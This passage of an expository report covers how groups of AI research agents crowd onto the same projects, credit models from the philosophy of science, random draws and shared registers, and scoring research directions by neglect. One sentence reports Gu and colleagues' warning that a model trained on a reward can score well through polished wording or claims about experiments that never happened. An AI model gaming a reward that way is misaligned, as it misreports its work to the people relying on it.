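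Better judgement wouldn't help them find this plan, since all three already judge both projects correctly. Trying to predict each other's choices doesn't help either if they think alike. If each expects the other two to choose A and so chooses B, the expected value drops to 5.25. They have to talk, let somebody assign the projects, or leave the choice to chance.

Say each draws a project at random, with a 65% chance of A. Each researcher then has a 32.5% chance of drawing A and succeeding, and a 17.5% chance of drawing B and succeeding, so the expected value is

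10 × (1 − 0.675³) + 6 × (1 − 0.825³) ≈ 9.56

That is a little under half of the possible gain. The draw falls short mainly because all three researchers still pick the same project about 32% of the time. The exact weight makes little difference, since weights proportional to the projects' values, which would give A 62.5%, yield 9.53. The number of researchers matters much more.

| Researchers | All choose A | Each draws, 65% on A | Best plan |
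|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.30 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 7.36 | 8.00 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 9.56 | 10.50 |
| 10 | 9.99 | 14.93 | 15.50 |

Drawing lots only makes a lone researcher less likely to work on the better project, and even two researchers do slightly worse by drawing lots than by both choosing A. With ten researchers, A is almost certain to succeed anyway, and drawing lots achieves nearly as much as the best plan.

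### How competition for credit spreads people out

Human researchers seldom draw lots for projects, and most are not assigned their projects. Kitcher explained in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) why they may still spread out. He imagined chemists who can use either of two methods to find the structure of an important molecule. His model assumes that everyone knows how each method's chance of success grows with the number of people using it.

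Suppose ten chemists are trying to find a molecule's structure. If all ten use method A, it has a 60% chance of working. If five use A and five use method B, A has a 55% chance and B has a 30% chance. If the methods succeed or fail independently, splitting the group raises the chance that somebody finds the structure from 60% to 68.5%. But if each chemist only wants to use the method more likely to work, all ten will choose A. Now suppose they want a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. With all ten on A, each has a 6% chance of winning. If one chemist alone on B would have a 10% chance, somebody will switch. Kitcher concluded that people with a selfish interest in fame can divide the work better than people who care only about the truth.

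Science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, a convention called the priority rule. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens found that this rule divides researchers among programmes better than a rule that rewards everyone who succeeds. His result assumes that each extra researcher raises a programme's chance of success by less than the one before, that society gains nothing from a second discovery of the same thing, and that scientists join the programme that offers them the most expected credit.

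The reason is that a weaker programme is useful only when the stronger one fails. If A has a 60% chance of success and B has 30%, B succeeds and A fails only 12% of the time. A rule that rewarded every success would reward B's researchers 30% of the time. The priority rule rewards them 21% of the time, if each side is equally likely to be first when both succeed. It still attracts too many people to B, but fewer than the other rule does. Kitcher argues that credit stops everyone from joining the stronger programme, and Strevens adds that the right kind of credit also stops too many from leaving it.

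In *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* (2011), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren study how researchers choose among projects that differ in importance and difficulty. In their basic model, equally able researchers each choose the project that offers them the most expected credit. A project's credit is proportional to its importance, and those who succeed at it share that credit. The three researchers above fit this model. When two work on A and one works on B, those on A can expect 3.75 points of credit each and the one on B can expect 3. Nobody would gain by switching projects, so competition produces the best plan.

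However, a small drop in B's value would change this. If B is worth 5.8 points instead of 6, working on it alone brings 2.9 points of credit, while joining the others on A brings 2.92. All three then work on A, and the expected value is 8.75 instead of 10.4. Kleinberg and Oren's main result is that sharing credit in proportion to importance generally fails to produce the best division of work, but that credit rules that seem unfair can fix this. One way is to give some projects more credit than they deserve. If B earned credit as though it were worth 7 points, somebody would work on it.

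The other way is to favour some researchers. Suppose that when several people succeed at A, the most famous one gets all the credit. The most famous researcher chooses A. The second would get credit for A only if the first failed. That chance is worth 2.5 points, so the second chooses B, which is worth 2.9. The third does best by joining A. Each researcher's expected credit now equals what they add to the total, and their choices match the best plan again.

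### Copies with nothing to compete for

None of these mechanisms works on agents that have no career. A model trying to identify the most valuable project has no reason to name the second best, and 1,000 copies of it don't compete for a prize. The copies resemble the chemists who only wanted to use the better method.

Training can make this worse. For example, the tournament used to train Scientific Thinker gave ideas no bonus for differing from others in their group. A developer could imitate how credit works in science by reducing an agent's reward when other agents reach the same result, but would then have to decide which results count as the same.

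Copies also have advantages over human rivals. An agent doesn't miss a promotion by working on B, and it has no reason to hide its plans or failed experiments from the others. Kleinberg and Oren needed clever rules because the researchers in their model wanted different things, but agents that share an aim only need a way to coordinate.

The bigger difference is that copies of a model make the same mistakes. Suppose A is worth 4 points and the model overrates it. Three copies working on A then produce an expected 3.5 points, while two on A and one on B would produce 6. Three people with separate judgement might not all have overrated A. The ten safety researchers in TASTE agreed on only 53% of comparisons before they talked. This disagreement made their opinions poor labels, but it would have spread the researchers over many projects.

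Copies may also fail in the same way once they start work. If three copies on A always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 50% instead of 87.5%. Three on A are then worth 5 points, and two on A with one on B are worth 8. Moving one agent from A to B gains 3 points, compared with 1.75 when the attempts are independent.

### How crowded the agents' choices are

In the study *Many agents, few projects*, the research group Averroes Labs let 120 AI agents each choose an AI safety project. Fantl (2026) reports in *Dear autonomous researcher* that their choices overlapped about as much as if they had been split evenly over 60 projects. When the same agents used a weighted random draw, that number rose to about 890.

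These figures make sense as a measure of how often two agents would choose the same project. They can't be counts of projects chosen, because 120 agents can choose at most 120. The 120 agents form 7,140 pairs. If the agents picked at random from 60 equally likely projects, about 119 pairs would match, and the group would cover about 52 projects. With 890 projects, about eight pairs would match, and the group would cover about 112.

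The experiment shows that a draw spreads agents out, but not that it leads to better research. Averroes Labs couldn't measure how much the draw lowers the quality of the projects chosen. It probably lowers it somewhat, since the draw will sometimes pick a project that the agent rates below its favourite. With the two projects above and weights in proportion to their values, an agent's project is worth 8.5 points on average instead of 10. Whether the group still benefits depends on how many other agents are choosing and how quickly the projects get worse further down the list, and nobody knows this for AI safety. Fantl thinks the trade-off is usually worth making in a field with many agents.

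Tang and Yang (2026) compared agents with people directly in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. They used five language models and five agent frameworks (software that organises a model's work) to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. Each run started from five related papers. The first version of the study, from May 2026, used 37,802 ideas in AI and machine learning only.

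Tang and Yang measured how widely ideas were spread by computing the average numerical distance between the texts of ideas in the same area. The average was 0.554 for AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers. The AI ideas were closer together in all of the 12 fields except mathematics. The strongest of the five models, GPT-5.4, had the narrowest spread, at 0.518, so better models don't obviously solve the problem.

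Part of the gap might come from the uniform style in which language models write, since a shared style can make texts measure as more similar than their content is. The distances also don't show how often two ideas amount to the same project. Averroes Labs's figures are more relevant to a laboratory, although they come from a much smaller experiment in one field.

Telling agents to be original doesn't make their ideas much more varied. The Agent Laboratory framework prompts its agents for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Their ideas were further from the starting papers than those of any other framework, but also the closest to one another. Agents given the same instruction to be original may all move away from existing work in the same direction.

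Agents can crowd into the same projects without following a field's consensus. The AI-generated ideas in Tang and Yang's study covered only 28.5% of the most common keywords in the next year's papers, compared with 36.5% for human papers that built on the same starting literature. In IdeaTaste, Zhong and colleagues also found that agents' proposals matched few later human papers. When agents disagree with the field but agree with each other, researchers can't tell from the literature that a project is crowded.

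A recent experiment in which agents carried out their research gave more mixed results. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents at 35 laboratories wrote studies and shared them on one server for twelve weeks. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose hypotheses and designs. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, the agents' studies covered about as wide a range of topics as human papers. But only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. Without human direction, the agents clustered around small open models and minor variations on existing benchmarks.

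Some of that clustering may reflect budgets, because an agent with little hardware can study only small open models. The range of topics may be partly due to the people who chose the themes. If so, the group's breadth came from the themes it was assigned, and the agents clustered when they chose for themselves.

### Whether variety improves results

Spreading out is useful only if it improves results. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, on a small scale, in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* Their agents attempted 22 machine-learning competitions, starting with up to five ideas for each. In one condition, the researchers removed the instructions that encouraged variety and told the agent to propose similar ideas. The share of tasks on which it tried no more than two kinds of method rose from 40% to 70%, and the share of attempts that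 won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search procedure and 8.4 with another.

However, the researchers also removed a cue that asked for simple ideas first and more advanced ones later, which may have made the ideas worse as well as more alike. The experiment tested a single agent on a task with a score, so the agent could try several ideas and keep the best. A group choosing research directions has no such score, so it may not recognise which of its varied projects turned out best.

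Du and Chung (2026) studied groups of agents working without a score in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*. In Station, their simulated research community, six agents running on three different models chose their own directions and read each other's papers. Each test gave the agents the main question of a published paper and measured how many of its findings they rediscovered. They rediscovered 62.7% on average over three papers. OpenAI's Codex, with one agent directing others, rediscovered 15.4% with the same total time for experiments.

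Station also has a supervising agent that makes the others stick to their plans, and the system regularly prompts agents to reconsider their direction. On one paper, removing both features lowered the recovery rate from 75.8% to 57.9%, still far above Codex's 6.1% on the same paper, so something else in Station must matter a great deal. It could as easily be the shared literature as the mixture of models, because Du and Chung didn't test a version with six copies of one model.

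### Ways to spread agents out

**Random draws.** In Averroes Labs's procedure, the agent splits its field into five to ten options, each with two or three example projects. It weights each option by how much promising work it contains, then draws one with a program, because language models are bad at choosing randomly without one. It splits the drawn option in the same way, repeating this until it has drawn a single concrete project. Three rounds with ten equally weighted options each lead to 1,000 possible projects. Agents that listed their options and then took their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents with no help.

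The main attraction is that the agents don't have to communicate, so the method works even between rival companies, but many agents have to adopt it. Fantl and his colleagues wrote an open letter recommending the draw and tested about 50 versions on some 5,300 agents, placing a link to it in their search results. A better title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that ran the procedure from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. In 221 attempts, OpenAI's agents never opened the letter while reviewing literature. Wording the advice as an order made agents skip it, and OpenAI's agents often objected that a web page had no authority over their task, which is a sensible reaction to a stranger's instructions. A laboratory that wants its own agents to draw lots can instruct them directly.

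A draw also can't select a project that the model never lists, and it doesn't correct a mistake in the weights that all the copies share. If every copy gives the monitoring study a weight of 1%, about one copy in 100 will work on it, however important it is.

If a laboratory knows enough about the projects, it can get the best plan, worth 10.5 points in the example, by giving each agent a different topic. Anthropic does this when it looks for security flaws in software, assigning separate agents to separate programs. This is easy with programs because somebody can list them all. Research questions are harder to list, and if one model writes the list, the list will have that model's blind spots.

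People could write the list instead, but their topics won't necessarily be better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search for ways to correct known faults in a model, such as deception. Starting the agents from experienced researchers' ideas didn't improve the results, so in a case like this the reason to assign topics would be to stop the agents from all choosing the same one. Human guidance may help more on open questions, because these faults came with benchmarks that showed each agent whether its method worked.

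**Shared registers.** Agents can also announce what they are working on in a public list. Suppose the three researchers choose in turn, and each picks the project where they would add more points. The first would add 5 points on A and 3 on B, so chooses A. The second would add 2.5 on A and 3 on B, so chooses B. The third would add 2.5 on A and 1.5 on B, so chooses A. This is the best plan, and they reach it without anyone assigning the projects.

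This works only if agents ask what they would add. An agent that takes other agents' interest as a recommendation will join the crowd, as listeners did when Salganik and Watts showed them false download counts. Anthropic has given parallel research agents a shared forum and a common store of code. The 936 agents in the twelve-week experiment also had a shared server and 229 chat rooms, but they still clustered. A register of finished studies comes too late to prevent two agents from starting the same study. Station comes closer to what is needed by requiring agents to submit a proposal and commit to it for a fixed period. Without such a commitment, agents could claim good projects and abandon them, while their claims kept other agents away.

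**Distinct tastes.** A laboratory could instead use several models, or give its agents judges trained on different scientists' preferences. In Tang and Yang's data, the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, which closes somewhat more than a third of the gap between AI ideas and human papers. The average distance between ideas from different frameworks was about the same, at 0.572. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, which may be why mixing them doesn't increase the distance more.

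Unlike a draw, using several models can also add projects that one model would have missed or underrated. The drawback is that some models have worse judgement than others. In IdeaTaste, reviewers gave one model's proposals less than half the overall rating of another's. An agent with poor judgement adds variety by working on bad projects. A laboratory could combine the remedies by letting several good models propose topics, assigning the most important ones and having the remaining agents draw from the rest.

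### When many should work on the same thing

Spreading out can also be a mistake. If project B were worth 2 points instead of 6, moving the third researcher there would lower the expected value from 8.75 to 8.5. In this example, B has to be worth at least a quarter as much as A to justify moving anyone from A. Spreading out also has a less obvious drawback if agents do better work where there is more literature, as Zampa's tournament of economics papers suggested, because more of them would end up on subjects where they are weak.

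Concentration also makes sense when projects are difficult. If each researcher has only a 10% chance of success, three on A are worth 2.71 points, while two on A and one on B are worth 2.5. The first two attempts will probably fail, so the third is still valuable. This supports putting many agents on one hard problem, which companies increasingly do. The start-up Autoscience runs 100 agents on the same task and keeps the best result, according to R&D World's *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*. The founder, who was raising money for the approach, calls it incredibly useful.

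On a much larger scale, OpenAI said in September that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days, as Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* recounts. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mostly add speed, and that their benefit on harder problems often shrinks very quickly. Shared weaknesses would explain such a pattern. Let *c* be the chance that a model can solve a problem at all, and *q* the chance that a given copy succeeds if it can. The chance that at least one of *n* copies succeeds is

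P = c × (1 − (1 − q)^n)

With *c* at 60% and *q* at 5%, ten copies have a 24% chance of success and 100 have almost 60%. Ten thousand copies do hardly any better, so adding a different model may help more than adding another 9,900 copies. Agents can also work on one problem without all doing the same thing. In the July attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised themselves into teams and divided up the work without being prompted to. A group that concentrates on one problem still has to choose among approaches, and the arithmetic of the three researchers applies to that choice too.

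Some projects need a minimum number of people or a minimum amount of compute. Suppose A has a 90% chance of success with three researchers and none with fewer, so it is worth 9 points only if all three join. Independent draws would staff it poorly, since three researchers who each have a 65% chance of choosing A would all choose it only 27% of the time. A laboratory with projects like this should form teams first and let each team draw or receive a project. Agents may also need to pool compute, since ten agents with 100 GPU hours each can't separately do a training run that needs 1,000.

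Replication is deliberate duplication, so a laboratory shouldn't let a rule against crowding prevent it. But it matters who repeats the work. In the earlier example, confirmation by a second team that would confirm only one in ten false findings raised a finding's chance of being true from 55% to about 91%. Another copy of the model that made the finding may repeat its mistakes. If it would confirm five in ten false findings, its confirmation raises the chance only to about 66%. A laboratory should therefore have a different model or a person repeat the work.

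## Using a popularity forecast to choose research

Agents that judge research the same way crowd into the same work because none of them considers what the others will do. A popularity forecast partly predicts what others will do, so an impact predictor can help a laboratory even if it doesn't accept the scores as a measure of value. An AI system that chooses its own research could use a predictor to sort the literature, to get weak evidence that a direction is useful, to estimate how soon others will act, or to provide a reward in training. These uses depend on different assumptions, and some have much better evidence than others.

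### Four jobs for an impact predictor

**Sorting the literature.** An agent starting on the monitoring study might find 3,000 relevant papers and have time to read 100. It can look up the citations of older papers, so a predictor helps only with recent ones. The forecast is useful here if the papers that others will cite are at least somewhat more worth reading than the rest, and a mistake usually wastes an hour or causes the agent to miss a useful paper. Tong and colleagues' judge is good at a very similar task, comparing finished papers with very different prospects. But its ranking wouldn't show which results will hold up. It would also probably rank unusual papers too low, so the agent could choose 20 of its 100 papers by subject alone.

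A popularity forecast can serve as a weak prior on whether a direction is worth pursuing. Suppose 10% of the directions on a list are worth pursuing given the laboratory's aims, and the predictor labels 40% of those popular but only 20% of the others. A direction labeled popular then has an 18% chance of being worth pursuing, up from 10%. Nobody has measured these percentages for real proposals. On TastyBench, where models were given only the core idea of each paper, they could barely predict citations. The laboratory might also count the same evidence twice if it uses a language model to judge value, because the model has already read much of the literature behind the forecast.

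**The estimate of how soon others will act** is λ, the yearly rate at which rivals would reach the same result. A citation forecast is a poor substitute, because most of the people who will cite a result would not have produced it. Counting the researchers who already work close to a question is more direct. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) compared the researchers who had studied a material or drug with those who had studied a property or disease. For most of the properties and diseases they examined, the more the two groups overlapped, the sooner somebody published a link.

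They also used the literature from before 2020 to pick 50 existing drugs that researchers were likely to try against COVID-19. Within a year, 38% of the picks were in registered clinical trials, compared with 10% for a method that looked only at the text of papers. If a share *f* of directions is taken up within *T* years, the average rate is

λ = −ln(1 − f) / T

so 38% in one year gives about 0.48. Seven months later the share had risen only to 42%, which means a rate of between 0.1 and 0.2 for the drugs that were left. Researchers take up the obvious candidates quickly and may leave the others for years, so a laboratory shouldn't apply one λ to a whole list. These are also rates of *attempts*. Results come later, if they come at all.

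When the forecast is used as a **training reward**, the predictor has to stay accurate on proposals that a model has learned to write to score well, which is where Goodhart's law does the most damage. Tong and colleagues showed that such training produces ideas that other language models prefer. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used individual researchers' ratings instead of citations. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas, and the team trained a separate reward model on each rater's ratings. Each reward model predicted its own rater's preferences in 77% to 92% of pairs, but the one trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings matched one PhD researcher's preferences in only 46%.

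Gu and colleagues warn that a model can get high rewards for polished descriptions or for claims about experiments that never happened. They therefore reworded each idea neutrally before scoring it and deducted points for faults such as misrepresenting earlier work. The two PhD researchers preferred the resulting ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older model, in 36 of 60 comparisons, which could be luck. Training demands more of a predictor than its other uses do, and has the least evidence of leading to better research.

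### Four directions and one score

To use λ, a laboratory has to combine it with estimates of its own. Let *p* be the chance that its attempt succeeds and *b* the yearly benefit if it does. With the formula for the value of getting a result sooner, and a discount rate *r* of 0.05, a direction scores

score = p × b / (r + λ)

Suppose the laboratory is considering four directions that cost the same.

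| Direction | b | λ | p | p × b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the popular reasoning method | 100 | 2 | 0.6 | 60 | 29 |
| B: a way to find errors in training data | 60 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 24 | 44 |
| C: a theory of when monitoring tools fail | 40 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 6 | 60 |
| D: a repair for a tool that few people use | 2 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10 |

A has the largest benefit and the best chance of success, so a laboratory that ignored its rivals would clearly choose it. But A ranks third once rivals are considered, because they would soon produce the reasoning method anyway. C ranks first despite its 15% chance of success, because rivals would take 20 years on average to produce the same result. D ranks last because its benefit is so small, even though it is more neglected than C.

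If the true benefit of C is a third of the laboratory's estimate, C scores 20 and drops below A. No popularity forecast could have revealed this mistake, because the forecast supplies only λ and the ranking also depends on the value judgement.

The estimates also affect one another. Rivals may be avoiding C because they tried it and failed. If the laboratory halves its estimate of *p* for this reason, C scores 30, well behind B and barely ahead of A. With the original *p*, if each project takes six months, A falls to about 10, about the same as D, while C only falls to 57.

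### Hypotheses that scientists would miss

Sourati and Evans also used their model of scientists' attention in reverse, to propose plausible hypotheses that researchers were unlikely to think of. They took the idea from the information scientist Don Swanson. One group of papers linked Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, to thick blood. Another showed that fish oil thins blood. Swanson proposed that fish oil might relieve the disorder. Few people could have suggested this, because hardly anyone worked in both fields. Experiments later supported his hypothesis.

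Sourati and Evans built a network to find such gaps automatically. It links the authors, materials and properties in each paper, and their program takes random walks through it. A walk starts at a property, such as ferroelectricity (an electric polarisation that can be reversed), and moves to a random paper that mentions it. It then moves to an author or material from that paper, then to another paper with the same author or material, and so on for up to 20 steps. Materials that the walks reach frequently are ones that specialists could easily come across through reading or colleagues. These walks predicted new energy materials about twice as accurately as a method based on text alone.

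For hypotheses that people would miss, they measured how many links separate a material from a property in the network. They measured plausibility separately, by how similarly the literature uses the two names. After putting both measures on the same scale, they combined them, in effect, as

S = (1 − |β|) × plausibility + β × distance

At β = 0 only plausibility counts. At β = −1 the program picks the candidates closest to the specialists, and at β = +1 it picks those furthest away, however implausible. Distance stands in for a low λ, and plausibility for *p*. The benefit *b* doesn't appear because every candidate in one search serves the same purpose, such as treating one disease. A laboratory choosing between unrelated projects would need to include *b*.

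### How they checked the proposals

Sourati and Evans gave the program only literature from before 2001, or before 2020 for COVID-19, and checked whether its proposals appeared in later publications. As β rose, fewer of them did. For the energy materials and about 70% of the diseases, those that did appear generally took longer. So the program found hypotheses that researchers were slow to reach.

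It is harder to check whether the hypotheses were any good, because most of the remote ones were never published. Sourati and Evans could calculate a score from existing theory or data for 178 of their 404 properties. They used quantum-mechanical calculations for materials that conduct heat and electricity in useful ways, and the distance between a drug's targets and the proteins involved in a disease for drugs. As β rose, the share of proposals that scientists went on to publish fell much faster than these scores, which mostly held up until β reached about 0.4. The best balance was usually at a β between 0.2 and 0.3. In some cases the proposals scored higher than the discoveries scientists published.

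This is good evidence that researchers' attention doesn't closely follow theoretical promise. It is much weaker evidence that the proposals would work, because Sourati and Evans didn't test them in a laboratory, and a drug can act close to a disease's proteins without helping anyone. They also found the best range for β with the same data they used to judge the results. Their definition of a discovery was loose too, since a drug counted as relevant to COVID-19 if it entered a trial, whatever the trial found. That definition suits an estimate of how soon others will act, but entering a trial is little evidence that a drug helps patients.

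### The same approach with language models

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, adapted the approach to research on language models. Counting links in a network fails there, because researchers publish so widely that almost any two ideas are within two steps of each other. They instead used a language model to break 16,068 conference papers into 273 recurring ideas. One trained model scores how well a combination of ideas fits together, and another estimates whether any group of existing authors has the background to think of it. The program ranks every combination of three ideas, favouring those that fit together but that existing groups are unlikely to think of. A language model then turns the top-ranked combinations into proposals.

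As a test, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025, ranked 1.14 million combinations of three ideas, and checked how many of the combinations in the 2025 papers were among the top 10,000. The 2025 papers contained 2,424 combinations, 1,411 of which had never appeared in an earlier paper. β is the weight on unavailability.

| β | 2025 combinations found | New combinations found |
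|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected by chance | 21 | 12 |

Giving unavailability a moderate weight found the most new combinations, over three times as many as chance. But the test counts a combination as a success if people published it within a year, while the method is meant to find combinations people would *not* soon publish. None of the combinations at β = 0.9 were published in that time, which could mean they are nonsense or far ahead of the field. Artiles and colleagues agree that only a study over many years could settle this.

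The availability score also seems too weak to estimate λ. In a test that matched authors new to the model with their real 2025 papers, the right match outranked a wrong one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was deliberately hard, because the paper's ideas were removed from the model's input about the author's work.

The main benefit was variety. By one measure, a set of 300 of their proposals contained the equivalent of 225 distinct ideas, compared with 57 for Claude Opus 4.7 when each request was separate and 198 when it could see its whole list. Ten raters gave the two sources the same average score for overall quality but found Claude's ideas more promising.

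### Errors in λ

C keeps its lead over B only while its λ is below about 0.09, which means a rival every 11 years on average instead of every 20. To tell these two rates apart, a laboratory could track how often others publish on similar neglected directions. In one year, others would publish on about 5% of them at the lower rate and 8% at the higher one. The laboratory would need to follow several hundred directions to detect the difference reliably, or fewer for longer.

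Publication records also tend to make λ look too low because they leave out projects that companies keep private and, as Artiles and colleagues note, failed attempts. Choosing the direction with the highest score makes the error worse. Suppose 100 directions are all identical to B, and the laboratory's estimates of λ are wrong by up to a factor of three either way. The direction it picks will seem to be worth about 111 points, although all of them are worth 44.

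Uncertainty alone can also raise a direction's value. If the λ of C is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1, its score is either 120 or 40, an average of 80. Putting the average rate of 0.05 into the formula gives only 60, so the laboratory should calculate the score for each plausible rate and average the scores.

### The El Farol problem

An otherwise accurate forecast can turn out wrong if many people act on it. The economist Brian Arthur illustrated this with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide separately whether to go, and they enjoy it only if at most 60 of them are there. If they all expect a crowd, nobody goes, and if they all expect a quiet night, all 100 go. As *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains, a forecast that most people share and act on turns out wrong in either case.

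Suppose 20 laboratories rank the four directions with the same estimates. They all avoid A because of its high λ and choose C. But these laboratories were the rivals that made A's λ high, so the forecast becomes wrong once they all act on it. If A's λ fell to 0.05, A would be worth 600 points, but nobody would be working on it. Twenty independent attempts at C would have a 96% chance of at least one success, and the twentieth attempt would add less than one percentage point to that chance.

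In Arthur's simulations, people used different rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the opposite of last week". Attendance fluctuated around 60 even though nobody coordinated them. *Shedding light on El Farol* reports that attendance can settle around the bar's capacity even when the agents have no intelligence and follow fixed rules. Variety in the rules therefore seems to matter more than how clever they are.

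This is only partly reassuring for AI systems. Laboratories that rely on a few leading models may all make similar forecasts. A laboratory also may not learn for a year or two that 19 others chose C, whereas people who go to the bar find out that evening whether it is crowded. Random draws would help, as they do within one group of agents. If each of the 100 people had a 60% chance of going to the bar, attendance would usually be between 50 and 70. Laboratories could also tell each other their plans, or at least forecast how many others will work on a direction once they have seen the same forecast.

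### Plausibility that comes from consensus

People looking for neglected directions need a way to reject nonsense, but the usual ways depend on the consensus they are trying to get away from. Sourati and Evans's plausibility score is based on how the literature uses words, and Artiles and colleagues' is based on which ideas past papers combined. Both scores can help find a gap between two groups of researchers, but neither is high for an idea that resembles nothing in the literature.

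Asking people doesn't remove the problem. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. The scientists rated hypotheses that were more like their own as more probable and feasible, but less novel. They may be partly right, since they presumably had reasons for their own hypotheses. But if familiarity raises ratings of *p*, unfamiliar directions will look worse than they are. A laboratory that put *p* for C at 5% instead of 15% would score it at 20 and drop it.

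Language models can't yet replace these ratings. Bao and colleagues found that the models' scores correlated with the scientists' at 0.35 at most and clustered around the upper middle of the scale. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that how plausible a text sounds is only weakly connected to whether it is true. It recommends separating the system that generates hypotheses from the checks that accept them, which should include searching for earlier work and for an experiment that could decide the question.

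The choice of experiment can have the same blind spot. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, gave two AI systems data that left out a narrow peak. The systems could fit several models to the data and then run the experiment for which the models' predictions differed most, which is normally a sensible way to learn. But the simplest curves all ran smoothly across the gap and gave similar predictions there, so the systems had no reason to sample it. Over 32 trials, both systems sampled the peak region less often than a random search did, and the one that relied more on differences between predictions missed the peak every time.

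When models agree because they share the same data, their agreement provides little evidence about areas where no one has data. Cang found that the systems succeeded when they tested the gap early and followed up on the results. A laboratory could likewise reserve some small experiments for directions that score badly only because no one has studied them.

### Has this led to better research?

Nobody has yet shown that a system chooses better research by combining a popularity forecast with a judgement of value. The closest attempt is by Artiles and colleagues, who had AI agents run small experiments on 40 proposals, ten from each of four methods. GPT-5.5 then compared the reports. Their method's reports had an average rank of 63 out of 100, against 57 for Claude's and 30 for random combinations. Ten proposals per method are too few to show a real difference between 63 and 57. GPT-5.5 agreed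 with individual experts on 68% of comparisons. It also rated the reports, and a report can be good even if the result is useless or someone else would soon have found it. Two members of the team co-founded a company that develops research-discovery tools.

*Hakken* (Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues, 2026) describes better experiments but a less relevant system. Hakken, built at Sony AI, predicts links between scientific concepts that no paper has yet reported. Biologists picked three predictions that they found interesting from about 1.5 million related to ageing, and an outside laboratory confirmed two. This is encouraging, but Besold and colleagues didn't compare these predictions with links the biologists would have chosen without Hakken. Hakken's scores measure how well the literature supports a link, which helps to estimate *p*. The biologists judged value themselves, and Besold and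 colleagues say that Hakken doesn't yet predict when a link will appear, so it doesn't estimate λ.

A laboratory could start to test its own forecasts with little effort. It could list 200 directions, estimate λ for each, and choose at random which of the closely ranked ones to pursue. After two years, it would count how many of the directions it had not pursued had been published by somebody else. If the estimates were right, the share would be about 63% for directions like B and 10% for directions like C. To check whether the benefits were as large as expected, it would also have to ask the people who used the results. It should keep the list private during the two years, because rivals who read it might change their plans.
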